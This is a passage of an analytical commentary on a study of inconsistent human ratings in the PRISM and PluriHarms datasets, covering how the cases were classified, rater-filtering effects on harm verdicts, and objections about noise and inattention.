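Some individual cases are still hard to explain as reasonable distinctions. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. Another person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version with injuries.

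### Forty-four cases from PRISM

Forty-four of the inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, replies and models. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but the researchers selected these cases because the ratings disagreed. They make up less than 4% of all 683 comparable pairs.

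The classification also depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues judge the content. They call a response a non-attitude when the exchange offers no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference when it can reasonably be judged in more than one way. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem either balanced or evasive. They report that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definition.

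Other cases could be classified differently. One rater gave two ratings, 89 and 15, to the same accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. The researchers count this as a non-attitude because nothing was wrong with the reply. But most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so the 15 could equally be a slip. When another rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, the researchers attributed the 47 to careless reading.

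Identical replies may also deserve different ratings in different conversations. In one case, the user thanked the model for its helpful advice, and the model said it was happy to have offered useful tips. The rater gave this reply 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The difference could reflect how useful the tips had been, even though the prompt, reply and model matched.

The other replies on the screen could affect ratings in the same way. If raters score several replies side by side, a plain greeting may get 10 next to three warmer ones and 100 next to a reply that makes no sense. Students in Hsee's study changed the price they would pay for a dictionary when they saw another one beside it. Such ratings would be a poor measure of the greeting on its own, but they could still reflect a stable preference between greetings. A fairer test of that stability would repeat the whole screen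 and the preceding conversation.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Inconsistency can affect what a model learns. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13-point gap, although the abstract describes the full 13 points as the shift caused by removing raters.

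They take the gap as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. The scale could produce some of the same pattern. A rater who considers nearly everything harmful and scores between 90 and 100 can never give two scores 15 points apart, whereas someone who uses the whole scale easily can. If the measure of inconsistency also includes pairs in which one request was worse, it counts against people who noticed the difference. Removing those people would then raise the average harm rating without making the remaining ratings more accurate.

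The 18.6% needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of raters at random, which would also change some close verdicts. It still shows that the choice of raters can decide what a model learns to treat as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better model.

### Noise and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that richer noise models could handle all this, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. They reply that the four types need different treatment, and that ordinary noise models work poorly when errors tend in one direction. The second point is weak, because a model could include a term for each rater's leniency. The first is stronger because, as the opening section explained, variation in someone's answers doesn't reveal its cause.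 Identifying the cause requires a dataset that repeats some questions word for word and rewords others.

Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and subject of the prompt. But someone can pass an attention check and still rate a greeting carelessly, because nothing seems to depend on it. The cause of the inconsistency makes little practical difference for greetings, since those ratings are useless for training either way, but it matters more for the reactor requests. If a rater misread one, a second look would correct the score. If the technical wording changed how dangerous the request seemed, the rater might give the same two scores again.
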